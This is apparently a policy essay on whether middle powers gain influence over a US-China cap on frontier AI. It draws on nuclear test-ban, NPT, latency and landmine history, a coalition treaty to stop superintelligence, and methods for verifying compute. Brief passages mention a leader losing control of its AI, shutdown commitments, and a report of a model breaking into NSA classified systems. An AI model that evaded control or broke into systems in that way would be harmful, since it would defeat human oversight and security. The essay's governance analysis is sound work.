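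Other governments would have good reason to doubt a shared program's promise to abide by a cap on AI development. While the program is behind, a cap barely limits it and holds back its rivals. Once it has caught up, the same cap stops its own progress, so the promise becomes harder to keep. Leicht suggests holding the coalition together by having members irrevocably commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure. That would deter members from leaving, but a cap would then strand hundreds of billions of dollars.

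The voting rule could make the promise to join the cap more believable. Suppose the founding treaty made joining automatic unless all six members voted to cancel. If each member independently had a 50% chance of later wanting to cancel, the chance that all six did would be under 2%, compared with 50% for a country acting alone. Requiring unanimity makes it hard for a bloc to sign a new treaty, but in this case it would also make it hard to cancel an existing commitment. A member could still leave and train alone, so the treaty would also have to prevent it from using the shared chips and models.

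The United States would probably find the promise easier to trust than China would. The program would run mostly on American chips, and Washington could stop selling them if the program broke the promise. Beijing would have no such leverage over a group made up largely of American allies, so it would depend on inspections. Having only a few core sites would make inspections easier, but occasional visits wouldn't be enough. At the training speed assumed earlier, one gigafactory with 100,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about a month, so inspectors who came every three months could miss an entire training run.

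## Does having its own AI lab win a country a say in the talks?

Supporters of national AI programs often say that a country with its own lab will have more influence over the rules. Abecassis and colleagues expect members of a shared program to gain such influence. A lab might help a country in distinct ways, by giving it standing, leverage or expertise.

A country has standing if the other governments accept that it belongs in the negotiation. It has leverage if it can give or withhold something they need. It has expertise if its officials know what is technically possible well enough to tell a workable rule from an empty one. The Netherlands has a lot of leverage over AI because ASML is Dutch, but no Dutch developer is known to have trained a model with more than 10^24 operations.

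Expertise doesn't guarantee a say either. In the summer of 1958, scientists from eight countries met in Geneva to study whether governments could detect violations of a nuclear test ban. Five of the eight, including Canada, France and Poland, had no nuclear weapons. When the political talks opened there that October, only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, the three countries that had tested a bomb, took part.

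### Britain joined the 1963 test ban, but France and China refused

Britain tested its first atomic bomb in 1952 and a true hydrogen bomb in November 1957. In July 1958 the United States agreed to share nuclear weapon designs with it. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan had been wary of any test ban before Britain had finished its tests and secured this help. Once both were done, he became the keenest of the three leaders on a deal.

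The talks kept stalling over inspections. The United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious earth tremors, and the Soviet Union regarded such visits as spying. On a trip to Moscow in early 1959, Macmillan proposed a fixed number of visits a year to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Both sides eventually accepted a quota in principle but never agreed on the number. By early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering two or three visits a year, and the United States wanted at least seven.

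That spring Macmillan urged President Kennedy to try again, and the two wrote jointly to Khrushchev proposing to send senior envoys to Moscow. The talks took only ten days in July because Khrushchev had announced that he would accept a ban that left out underground tests, which made inspections unnecessary. The Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It names Britain as one of three "original parties", and all three must consent to any amendment. In 1991, Britain and the United States opposed an attempt to turn it into a complete ban.

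France had tested its first bomb in February 1960. President Charles de Gaulle refused to sign the treaty, even after Kennedy offered to discuss nuclear help that would make French tests in the atmosphere unnecessary. China, which was a year away from its first test, called it a fraud. France continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

Britain, France and China all had a nuclear-armed ally in the late 1950s, so alliance alone doesn't explain why only Britain signed the test ban. It mattered more whether the ally shared its technology. The United States had refused France the kind of help it gave Britain. The Soviet Union had promised China a sample bomb but withdrew the offer in June 1959, citing the test ban talks as a reason. China's leaders therefore had grounds to see the ban as a deal that worked against them.

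The three programs were also at different stages, so the ban restricted Britain much less than France or China. Britain already had a hydrogen bomb and American designs, and it could keep testing underground in Nevada, as it had since 1962. France had tested only fission bombs and China had tested nothing. Both wanted hydrogen bombs, which were much easier to develop with tests in the open air, and both later tested their first ones that way.

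These differences all favor the same outcome, so a comparison of three countries can't show which difference mattered most. It is also hard to attribute Britain's enthusiasm for a ban to its bomb, because Macmillan faced a public frightened of radioactive fallout, as did governments that had no bomb. The bomb gave Britain its place in the talks, and American help let it support a ban without giving up too much.

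Britain's influence had limits too. It persuaded the leaders to keep talking and came up with the inspection quota, but it couldn't get the two sides to settle on a number between three and seven. Washington and Moscow might well have reached the 1963 deal without Britain.

An AI program can resemble any of these cases. A government that is satisfied with a model well below the frontier and trusts its access to better American ones can support a cap as easily as Britain supported the ban. A government that started its program because it doubted that access, and wants to catch up, is closer to France. The suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 gave governments a reason to move toward the French position. Kennedy's late offer to de Gaulle suggests that Washington can't count on regaining their support by restoring access.

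### Bargaining with a bomb that doesn't exist yet

Few middle powers could build a frontier model now, but several might become able to. The nearest nuclear equivalent is "latency", the ability to build a bomb without having built one. Researchers usually define it by whether a country can enrich uranium or extract plutonium from used reactor fuel, because getting the explosive material is the hardest part of making a bomb.

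Countries that had the means to build nuclear weapons, but had not built any, have asked for many things. According to *Atomic Leverage* (Volpe 2017), Japan used its civil nuclear program to press Washington for the return of Okinawa, and Italy wanted more military help through NATO. In the early 1990s, North Korea threatened to produce plutonium for weapons unless it got energy aid.

Volpe explains why this sometimes works. The country must convince others that it will build the bomb if they refuse its demands, and also that it won't build one if they agree. Moving closer to a bomb makes the threat more believable and the promise less so. Suppose that others believe the threat with probability x and the promise with probability 1 − x, and that a deal requires both. The chance of a deal is then

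x(1 − x)

which is 9% when x is 10%, 25% when x is 50%, and 9% again when x is 90%. The formula is a simplification, but it gives the shape that Volpe describes in NPS Foundation's *Tristan Volpe, PhD*, an upside-down U with little leverage at either end. In the cases of South Korea, Japan and North Korea, Volpe found that the best position was usually the ability to produce the explosive material.

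The statistical evidence is less encouraging for latent countries. In *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, Mehta and Whitlark compared latent countries with others on a range of military and economic outcomes. They counted a country as latent in a given year if it had no nuclear weapons but had a working enrichment or reprocessing plant, larger than laboratory scale, on its own soil. According to Malandra's slides on the paper, 22 countries qualified between 1945 and 2012.

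They tested seven hypotheses. Five described ways in which latency might help or embolden a country:

- Rivals would be less likely to start a military dispute with it.
- It would be more likely to start disputes itself.
- It would be more likely to receive American military aid.
- It would be more likely to receive American economic aid.
- Its threats would succeed more often.

The other two predicted that latency would attract military disputes and American sanctions. They counted only disputes in which somebody died, to focus on serious threats. They also controlled for factors such as alliances with the United States, lasting rivalries, military strength and income.

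They concluded that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". Latent countries were no less likely to be the target of a dispute, but they were more likely to start one and to face American sanctions.

The sanctions result is hard to interpret, because the United States may have been punishing attempts to build a bomb. Whitlark and Mehta later found, in *Hedging Our Bets* (2019), that 17 of the 22 latent countries that never acquired nuclear weapons had run a weapons program at some point. They also think latency can help a country bargain with its own protector, and cite West Germany, which bargained hard with Washington over what it would get for giving up the bomb.

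A yes-or-no measure of nuclear latency also puts Japan and Iran in the same group. In *Influence Without Arms* (2024), Fuhrmann used data on about 250 sites in 33 countries to separate countries that were racing to build a bomb from those that were not. He then compared how similarly pairs of rivals voted at the United Nations before and after one of them became latent, from 1946 to 2010. Their positions moved 8 to 12% closer for at least six years if the latent country showed restraint, but 10 to 32% further apart if it was racing for a bomb. An average over both groups could easily show no benefit. However, UN votes are a weak measure of bargaining power, and a government's intentions are much harder to classify than its nuclear facilities.

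Iran's experience is a test of these ideas. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) argues that Iran's ability to build a bomb quickly may have discouraged stronger American action early in the regional war that began in October 2023. Iranian officials then threatened to build one if Israel attacked, but Israel and the United States bombed Iran in June 2025 anyway. The paper says Iran arguably met all of Fuhrmann's conditions for success, so the failure counts against the theory. But two months before the strikes, *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons* (Fuhrmann 2025) warned that some American and Israeli officials thought Iran was set on building a bomb. If they did, Iran had not met the condition of convincing others of its restraint.

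### What would AI latency look like?

A threat to build something gives a country leverage only if someone else wants to prevent it. Fuhrmann points out that Japan's ability to build nuclear weapons would stop giving it leverage over Washington if the United States came to welcome a Japanese bomb. Most national AI programs face this problem now. The United States doesn't try to prevent France from training a larger model, and American companies sell France the chips, so France would gain little by offering to stop.

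If Washington and Beijing agreed on a cap, each would start to care whether France could exceed it, and a French promise to stay below it would have some value. A program could thus give a country little influence over whether the leaders negotiate a cap, but more influence over the details once they do.

Being able to train a better model matters more for winning a say in the talks than already having one. The closest AI equivalent of a uranium plant is a large stock of chips and people who know how to use them. Fuhrmann finds that laboratory-scale nuclear work, such as South Korea's, helps much less than a full-sized plant. By analogy, a country that has trained one modest model on a rented cluster would have little to bargain with, while one with several hundred thousand chips might have more, even if its own models were poor.

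The country would also have to convince both leaders that it would stop. If its government described the program as a race to the frontier, its promise to stop would be less believable, and the leaders might cut off its supply of chips.

### Who took part in 2025 and 2026?

None of the talks in these two years set a limit on AI development, so they are an imperfect test of who would negotiate one. The UN's global dialogue on AI governance is open to every member state, and the AI summits in Paris and New Delhi drew dozens of governments, so attendance at these is weak evidence that having a lab helps a country get a seat. The smaller meetings are a better test, and the table shows which of their participants, other than the United States and China, are known to have trained a model above 10^24 operations.

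| Talks | Middle powers and others taking part | Known to have trained above 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica launch, December 2025 | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom | Japan, South Korea |
| G7 summit in Evian, June 2026 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, United Kingdom; guests included Brazil, India, Kenya and South Korea | Canada, France, Japan, South Korea |
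| US-China AI dialogue, from September 2026 | None | None |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, United Arab Emirates, United Kingdom | Japan, South Korea, United Arab Emirates |

Six middle powers are known to have trained a model using more than 10^24 operations. Of these, only Japan and South Korea joined Pax Silica at its launch, and their published training runs are the smallest of the six. Both are important chip suppliers and American allies, which probably explains the invitation better than their models do. Canada has a stronger AI developer than most of the launch members but still has not joined. France belongs through the EU, though it at first opposed the EU's entry, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). France could hold up that decision because it is an EU member, and it could have done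 so without its AI lab Mistral.

The G7 summit in Evian is the best evidence for the view that having its own AI lab wins a country a say in the talks. Mistral's Arthur Mensch joined the leaders' working lunch on AI, along with the heads of AI companies from Japan, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom, according to Axios' *New global order* (2026). Cohere's Aidan Gomez attended too. The plan was for each G7 country to be represented by a company chief, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026).

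But the governments were there because they belong to the G7, whose membership has not changed since the 1970s except while Russia belonged. France was the host. The companies also varied widely. Germany's Black Forest Labs is best known for generating images, and Britain's Synthesia makes videos with artificial presenters. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* attributes the mix to France's wish to make the discussion look global rather than purely American. South Korea was a guest, and its developers produced eight of the notable models that Epoch AI counted for 2025, yet The Next Web's list includes no Korean company. Countries seem to have got their companies into Evian, rather than being invited because of them.

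The European governments at the lunch did not bargain as equals either, since they were asking for access to American models. The labs with the most standing at Evian were American. Trump and senior officials discussed an American-led effort to coordinate global AI standards, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI met separately with many of the national leaders, who told him they wanted AI companies to be dependable partners.

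Mensch's presence may still have mattered in ways that public accounts don't show, since the lunch was closed to the press. The lunch put a European developer in front of Trump while the leaders discussed who should get access. But an agreement among the G7 would not bind China, which the G7 Research Group notes is outside the forum. And neither Mistral nor Cohere got its country into the US-China dialogue, the only one of these talks that included both governments that would have to agree to a cap at the frontier today.

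### Does leverage come from supply chains instead?

Many analysts think middle powers should look for influence elsewhere. Leicht argues that developers such as Mistral and Cohere can follow the frontier but not reach it, and that governments may waste years and a lot of political capital pretending they can. A government that has invested in a national champion may also push its hospitals and businesses to use a worse model. Leicht would rather have middle powers use the parts of the AI supply chain they control to bargain together for guaranteed access to American models.

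An essay from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, lists other sources of leverage for middle powers. They could host data centers in return for guaranteed access, buy shares in AI companies, become such large customers that cutting them off would hurt the sellers, or threaten to send their chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The essay suggests using this leverage to demand a slowdown if the United States seems headed for global dominance, and advises against building national frontier models.

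Events in 2025 and 2026 mostly fit this view. Supply-chain countries joined Pax Silica with or without large models, and a training run well below the frontier gives neither Washington nor Beijing much reason to make concessions.

Still, supply chains are difficult to use as leverage. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, favors coalitions built on supply-chain strengths but notes that after Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea developed its own suppliers, which reduced Japan's leverage. Brookings warns that openly using European, Japanese or Korean supplies to pressure Washington would invite the confrontation that these countries want to avoid. Many countries also have no such supplies to withhold, including Canada and the United Arab Emirates, which control no step of chipmaking comparable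 to Dutch lithography or Korean memory.

For them, a national model might at least serve as a fallback. Suppose an access deal creates benefits worth 100, and the two sides evenly split whatever they gain compared with having no deal. A country with no fallback gets 50. If the country has a model worth 20 to it when talks fail, the deal adds only 80, and the country gets 20 plus half of that, or 60. The model improves its terms by 10, even though the country never uses it.

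The improvement in terms is half the value of the fallback, so a poor model adds little. It adds even less if the country could download a decent foreign model for free. Brookings notes that Chinese models close to the frontier are available very cheaply. If one of those were worth 15 as a fallback, the national model would improve the terms by only 2.5. The national model becomes more valuable if the downloads stop or if the government doesn't trust Chinese software. Leicht doubts that anyone should rely on such models, because they are usually a generation behind and their developers could stop releasing them.

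Having its own AI lab to fall back on lets a country refuse bad terms for access to someone else's model, but it doesn't give the country a vote on how large that model may be.

Expertise is probably the most useful thing a trailing laboratory can offer, but a government has to be able to rely on it. The British scientists at the 1958 meeting worked for the state, whereas Mistral's engineers work for a company that has already said it won't slow down. If France asked them whether a proposed cap was workable, they would have a commercial interest in the answer. A public laboratory, such as the one behind Switzerland's Apertus, would have less of a conflict of interest.

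Leicht does accept one argument for a national champion, which is that a developer such as Mistral could act as a shared fallback for European allies if the United States cut them off. But if Mistral served them all, the other countries could have that fallback without starting their own programs.

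## Can countries without frontier AI broker an agreement?

A country can write rules for a technology it doesn't have. Ireland had no nuclear weapons and no nuclear industry when it drafted the promises at the center of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Getting countries that have the technology to accept rules that restrict them is harder.

### Ireland and the spread of the bomb

In October 1958 Frank Aiken, Ireland's foreign minister, asked the UN General Assembly to recognize the danger of nuclear weapons spreading beyond the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, the only countries that had them. When one paragraph of his draft resolution came to a vote, more delegations abstained than supported it, so Aiken withdrew the draft and tried again the next year.

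The 1959 version passed with American support, but the Soviet bloc abstained. In 1960 the Soviet Union voted for a new text and the United States abstained, partly because the text called for commitments that nobody could verify. Ireland kept changing the wording, and in December 1961 the Assembly adopted a third resolution without a vote. It called for a treaty in which nuclear states would promise not to hand over their weapons or the knowledge to make them, and all other states would promise not to make or acquire any. Those promises became the first two articles of the NPT.

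The treaty took almost seven more years. The superpowers agreed on the main text only after the United States gave up its plan for a nuclear fleet run jointly with NATO allies, which Moscow saw as a step toward West German access to nuclear weapons. In August 1967 the two superpowers submitted identical drafts to the negotiators in Geneva. Countries without nuclear weapons then won some changes, including a firmer promise by the nuclear states to negotiate on disarmament. The Soviet government invited Aiken to be the first to sign in Moscow.

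Ireland proposed the idea and kept promoting it, and the superpowers took it over once it suited them. It probably helped that the Irish proposal restricted countries without nuclear weapons far more than countries with them.

### Eight countries and an ambiguous memorandum

The disarmament conference that opened in Geneva in March 1962 included eight countries from outside NATO and the Warsaw Pact: Brazil, Burma, Egypt, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria and Sweden. The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how to check compliance with a nuclear test ban. On 16 April the eight proposed a compromise in which existing national monitoring stations would send their readings to a commission of scientists, who would look for signs of a secret test. A government would have to answer the commission's questions about a suspicious event, and it could invite the scientists to visit the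 site.

The memorandum didn't make clear whether a government could refuse a visit. The Soviet Union read the visits as voluntary, while the United States and Britain read them as an obligation. Both sides therefore accepted the memorandum as a basis for negotiation, then argued about what it meant. In 1963 they gave up on banning underground tests and banned all other nuclear tests, in talks that included Britain but none of the eight countries that wrote the memorandum.

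The compromise was acceptable because it was vague, which also kept it from settling anything. Still, neither superpower could have proposed the same text, because the other would have suspected a trick. Some of the eight also had something to lose from a test ban. Sweden was researching nuclear weapons at the time, and India was building a plant to extract plutonium.

### Two bans without the largest possessors

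By 1996 governments had spent years trying to restrict antipersonnel landmines in a UN forum that worked by consensus, but had produced only weak rules. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed a conference in Ottawa by inviting every government to come back in 14 months and sign a complete ban. Most of the diplomats present hadn't expected this. Austria wrote the first draft, and the final talks in Oslo allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority, so no single country could block the text.

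At the Oslo talks on banning landmines, the United States asked for an exception for Korea and a long delay before the ban took effect. The other countries refused, and the United States withdrew from the talks. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the treaty. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan have never joined.

The ban still changed how some countries that had mines behaved. Italy, once among the biggest exporters of mines, joined. More than 50 countries used to make antipersonnel mines, and only about a dozen still do or reserve the right to. Members kept their promises for decades, but between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the treaty because of the threat from Russia, which never joined.

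The same approach achieved much less on nuclear weapons. In July 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty that bans them. No country with nuclear weapons took part in the talks, and the Netherlands, the only NATO member that did, voted against the treaty. The United States, Britain and France said they did not intend ever to join. The treaty took effect in 2021 and has more than 70 members, nearly all of which had already promised under the NPT not to acquire nuclear weapons. It added some new duties, such as a ban on hosting another country's weapons, but few members had to change what they were doing.

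In 1967, Latin American countries led by Mexico agreed to a treaty banning nuclear weapons from the region. In it, they asked the nuclear powers to promise not to use these weapons against the treaty's members.

| Initiative | Led by | What it asked of possessors | What the largest possessors did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolutions on the spread of nuclear weapons, 1958–61 | Ireland | Don't pass the bomb on | Three joined the resulting treaty by 1970, France and China in 1992 |
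| Test-ban memorandum, 1962 | Eight countries outside the blocs | Stop testing and answer scientists' questions | Accepted it as a basis for talks, then disagreed about its meaning |
| Latin American nuclear-free zone, 1967 | Mexico | Don't use nuclear weapons there | All five had accepted by 1979 |
| Landmine ban, 1997 | Canada | Destroy all antipersonnel mines | The United States, Russia and China stayed out |
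| Nuclear weapons ban, 2017 | Austria, Mexico and others | Disarm | None joined |

The possessors joined when the rule required little of them or mostly held other countries back. Five cases can't prove a general law, but the pattern is awkward for a middle power that wants to broker an AI agreement. The United States and China might well accept a rule that keeps everybody else away from the frontier, as the nuclear powers accepted the NPT. A rule that also stops their own frontier development is closer to the 2017 ban, which the nuclear powers have not joined. So the deal Washington and Beijing are most likely to accept is the one that middle powers with AI programs have most reason to resent.

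### A plan to start without the superpowers

Alex Amadori, Gabriel Alfour, Andrea Miotti and Eva Behrens, of the AI safety campaign organizations Conjecture and ControlAI, have proposed a treaty that middle powers could begin on their own. They want to stop anyone, including the superpowers, from building AI far more capable than humans (superintelligence).

They start from the position of a country that can't win the race. Whoever automates AI research first, they argue, could keep widening its lead until nobody could resist it. A middle power can't catch up or make the leaders stop, so it may ally with one of them and hope that the winner respects its independence. They call this the "Vassal's Wager". The bet also fails if the winner loses control of its own AI. Most middle powers should therefore prefer that nobody finishes the race. The plan has five main parts:

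1. Members accept a common system of limits and inspections, such as the one in the draft by Scher and colleagues.
2. The agreement takes effect once its members have at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its people.
3. Members restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders, and imports of AI services from them.
4. If an outsider crosses agreed red lines in AI research, all members respond together. The penalties rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, then complete economic isolation.
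5. In extreme cases, members may treat dangerous AI research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defense.

The 20% condition makes signing safer because an early member gives up nothing and provokes nobody until enough others have signed. Acting together also reduces each member's risk by spreading any retaliation across the group. Each new member makes membership more valuable and staying out more damaging. Eventually either superpower could badly weaken the other by joining, and the one left outside would face the rest of the world alone.

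The output half of the condition is easier to meet than the population half. The EU, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia together have about 30% of world output but only about 9% of the world's people. Adding India would raise their share of population well past 20%. Without India, they would need something like Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil combined. Most of these countries have no chips to withhold and have urgent uses for cheap AI, so the coalition would have to offer them something to join.

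Neither threshold takes chips into account, so a coalition could meet both without the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea or Taiwan. It would then have very little to withhold from the leaders in AI. With those four it could do the leaders real damage, though some of the four depend on American troops, and the Dutch company ASML builds a key part of its most advanced chipmaking machines in California.

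### What happens when Washington offers a side deal?

The United States could approach members one at a time, threatening some with tariffs and offering others better access to AI. A member deciding whether to leave might compare two sums. Let p be the amount by which its departure lowers the coalition's chance of success, V the value it places on stopping superintelligence, F the penalty that the others impose on deserters, C the cost of staying in, and O the value of Washington's offer. It stays if

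p × V + F > C + O

Suppose that leaving lowers the chance of success by two percentage points, and that C and O are each 5. With no penalty for leaving, the government stays only if V is above 500, or 100 times the cost of membership. A penalty of 4 lowers that threshold to 300. A government takes the offer if it doubts that superintelligence is possible or thinks other countries will uphold the agreement without its help.

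One of the four authors accepted in reply that the first version of the plan hadn't dealt with this objection, and suggested very heavy penalties for defection, which would raise F. The same author said the plan ultimately depends on members being deeply convinced of the danger, which would raise V. On this view, a government that expects an American superintelligence to end its independence is difficult to bribe.

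Conviction would keep governments in a coalition better than heavy penalties would. Penalties would make some governments stay, but they would deter others from joining, and the remaining members would lose trade by enforcing them. Conviction has neither drawback, but it is lacking. A coalition of governments that already shared it would need few penalties, and it would look a lot like the group that wrote the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

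The paper treats timing as a serious problem. Leaders who thought superintelligence was only a few years away might accept enormous economic losses for a chance at permanent dominance, so economic pressure alone could fail. The paper's fallback is that harsh measures would at least slow the superpowers while middle powers prepared to use force. The UN Charter recognizes self-defense "if an armed attack occurs", and few governments would accept that training a model is one. Both superpowers also have nuclear weapons and a veto in the Security Council.

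### Leicht's case against outside pressure

Leicht thinks this plan honestly shows what it would take to stop AI development from outside, and why nobody should try. The plan has no "off-ramps" that would let members back out gradually if it went wrong, and any member that defected would gain a great deal. Leicht cannot imagine such a varied group of governments agreeing to it.

The criticism extends to milder efforts. A government with a large market can sometimes regulate foreign companies, because it is cheaper for them to follow its rules everywhere than to make a separate product. Leicht thinks this works when officials settle the details before politicians notice. But presidents now pay attention to AI, and American developers can ask Washington for help if they find a European rule too annoying. The EU has repeatedly delayed enforcement of its AI Act, although Leicht considers the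 safety chapter of the accompanying code of practice effective. Leicht thinks the UN has no real power over an issue when a major power objects.

Leicht also argues that trying to broker an agreement does harm. In the United States, it lets opponents describe AI safety as a European import. In middle powers, it makes safety advocates look like people who would use their country's scarce influence to help the rest of the world. Leicht wants them to help their own governments prepare for AI instead, for example by defending against criminals who misuse it and dealing with lost jobs and tax revenue. A middle power that did this well might one day be strong enough to affect how others develop AI.

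Events in 2026 suggest that foreign pressure did little to change US AI policy, but they are weak evidence that safety advocates caused American hostility to global AI governance. Before the December summit of the G20, a group of large economies, a White House official said that Washington would press members not to create new AI oversight bodies, according to Stan (2026) in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*. The US government did adopt voluntary checks before release, but its own agencies pushed for them. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, quotes the head of the National Security Agency as saying that Anthropic's Mythos model broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours, and says this led to the executive order. American hostility to global governance is older than the campaign for an AI treaty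 and also covers trade, climate and health.

### The reply from supporters

Supporters mostly accept that no middle power can broker an agreement alone. In June 2026, officials, advisers and advocates met at the British High Commission in Ottawa to discuss the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by Bengio. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that attendees wanted middle powers, perhaps led by Canada, to create a new authority over AI companies, separate from the United States and China. One adviser said that if Prime Minister Carney called for a pause now, "nothing would happen". The adviser took this as a reason to build a coalition, but Leicht would draw a different conclusion.

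Another speaker, just back from California, reported that people working on frontier models at the big American laboratories wanted middle powers to "step up to the plate" because they didn't trust their own government to act in good faith. Such support would be useful if it were widespread. But the report is secondhand, from an advocate speaking without attribution, and worried employees haven't stopped their companies from training larger models. The group hoped Carney would lead, but in the same week he reportedly agreed that the United States could lead a coalition on AI.

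Miotti has a stronger answer to the objection that AI safety looks like a foreign cause. In late 2025, a call to prohibit superintelligence won support from Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. More than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada have also warned that AI could cause human extinction and asked for binding limits. Miotti thinks that governments could enforce a ban now, partly because satellites can see large data centers, but that they might not be able to in a few years.

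Miotti helped write the plan for middle powers to start alone, but in this essay asks the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home first and then bring in other countries. The two ideas are compatible, since a coalition could be the fallback if Washington refuses, but the second would have a country with frontier AI act first.

The essay from Forethought instead advises middle powers to build up factories, robots and semiconductors that will still be valuable when AI is powerful, then bargain for a guarantee that a superintelligence, once built, will refuse to crush them. This plan assumes the race will continue. It requires far less unity than an embargo, but middle powers would have to trust a guarantee about how someone else's AI behaves.

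### Brokers at work in 2025 and 2026

The leaders of Norway and Finland organized the closest thing so far to a coalition of the willing. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), published on 21 September, asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators. It asks governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI passes agreed thresholds. The first signatories were the leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the European Commission. Only two of the 20 countries, Canada and the United Arab Emirates, are known to have trained a model using more than 10^24 operations.

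*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed the call. The first 20 signatories together have roughly 15% of world output and 6% of world population, so they would meet neither of the 20% conditions in the plan for a middle-power treaty. The text they signed also requires them to give up nothing. By 2 November, about 30 countries had signed, according to Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026) ("Norway asks the EU to focus on concrete results in AI").

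On 9 November nine governments, including Canada, France, Japan, Norway and Britain, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) along with nine companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Neither the United States nor China signed. In the declaration, developers promise to build ways to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. So governments with no authority over a company can still get a promise from it, but they can't enforce that promise, and it doesn't limit how large a model may be.

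Britain wants to go further when it chairs the G20 in 2027. It is a mixed case, because Google DeepMind is based in London but owned by an American company. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has presented the country as an "honest broker" for a global agreement, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. The proposed Manchester Compact would cover human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Enikos, a Greek news site summarizing Politico's reporting, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions, disagreements inside the British government and a very tight schedule. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks Britain can lead but needs both superpowers on board. The G20 at least includes both, unlike the Norwegian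 and Finnish call.

Superpowers sometimes object more to the forum than to the subject. Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that in late 2025 the United States voted against a UN resolution on the danger of building AI into the systems that control nuclear weapons, although the resolution only encouraged states to study the problem together. A year later, by Bessent's account, Trump and Xi agreed between themselves that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. A broker that cared mainly about the result would count that as progress, even though no broker seems to have arranged it.

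Singapore had more success with a more modest goal, agreement on research priorities. In April 2025 its government brought together more than 100 researchers from 11 countries, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and leading Chinese institutions such as Tsinghua University. The resulting Singapore Consensus, published that May, lists priorities for research on how to measure the risks of AI systems, build systems that behave as intended, and monitor and control them once they are running. It also identifies research that rivals could share because a failure anywhere would hurt them all, much as competing aircraft makers share information about accidents.

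The participants came as experts and did not commit any government, so we can infer little from the Consensus about which governments would sign a cap. It is good evidence that scientists from both countries can agree on what is worth studying, and that a small state can host them. Singapore does have a national program, but it builds modest models for Southeast Asian languages, some of them based on American and Chinese models, so it is clearly not a competitor.

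Spain and Costa Rica had a similar success at the UN, where their ambassadors led the talks that created its scientific panel on AI. The General Assembly approved the panel in August 2025 without a vote.

### Nothing to protect, or nothing to give?

A country without frontier AI has no national AI company telling it that a proposed rule is unworkable. Both superpowers can also accept a text from it without giving the other a victory, which is how Ireland's resolution and the 1962 memorandum got as far as they did. Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* goes further and argues that middle powers must now build safety frameworks because the superpowers have chosen to compete. It adds that they will have to work closely with Silicon Valley.

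However, countries without frontier AI give up nothing by signing a limit on it, so a pledge from Iceland not to train models above 10^26 operations would reassure nobody. Leaders in Washington can also dismiss a cap proposed by countries that have no AI companies to restrict, much as the nuclear powers dismissed the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Canada was in a stronger position on landmines because it destroyed its own stock while asking other countries to do the same.

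But a country without an AI lab can still have something to give up. The Netherlands would lose sales if ASML stopped supplying countries outside an agreement, and Gulf states would lose tenants if they refused to host training runs the agreement forbids. Offers like these affect what the leading countries and their rivals can do. Having a national model well below the agreement's compute cap adds little to what a country can offer, so France would give up little more than Iceland by promising to stay under 10^26 operations this year.

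Not having a laboratory is therefore a mild advantage in drafting a text, hosting scientists or keeping talks going. It makes little difference in getting a superpower to accept a limit that requires it to give up a lot, because none of the brokers above managed that, whatever technology they had. The nuclear powers did accept Mexico's rule for Latin America, but they gave up little by promising not to use nuclear weapons there. They took up the Irish idea when they wanted its result. Until the United States and China want a cap, the most a middle power can do is probably to prepare a good text and debate its difficult wording in advance.

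## Does building models teach a country how to verify an agreement?

Much of the difficult wording in a compute cap would be about how to verify compliance. Supporters of national programs argue that countries with their own laboratories would supply better inspectors. Whether they are right depends on what the inspectors would have to do.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a MIRI report, lists dozens of verification methods and estimates how soon each could be ready. It assumes that a cheating government would be willing to spend billions to fool inspectors. Most of the methods need years of research, but Scher and Thiergart think physical access to data centers can often make up for missing technology.

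### Finding and counting the chips

Counting a country's declared chips is fairly easy. Inspectors would check serial numbers and install cameras to keep anyone from removing chips between visits. Scher and Thiergart think this could start within a year. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) also rates on-site inspection as an established method.

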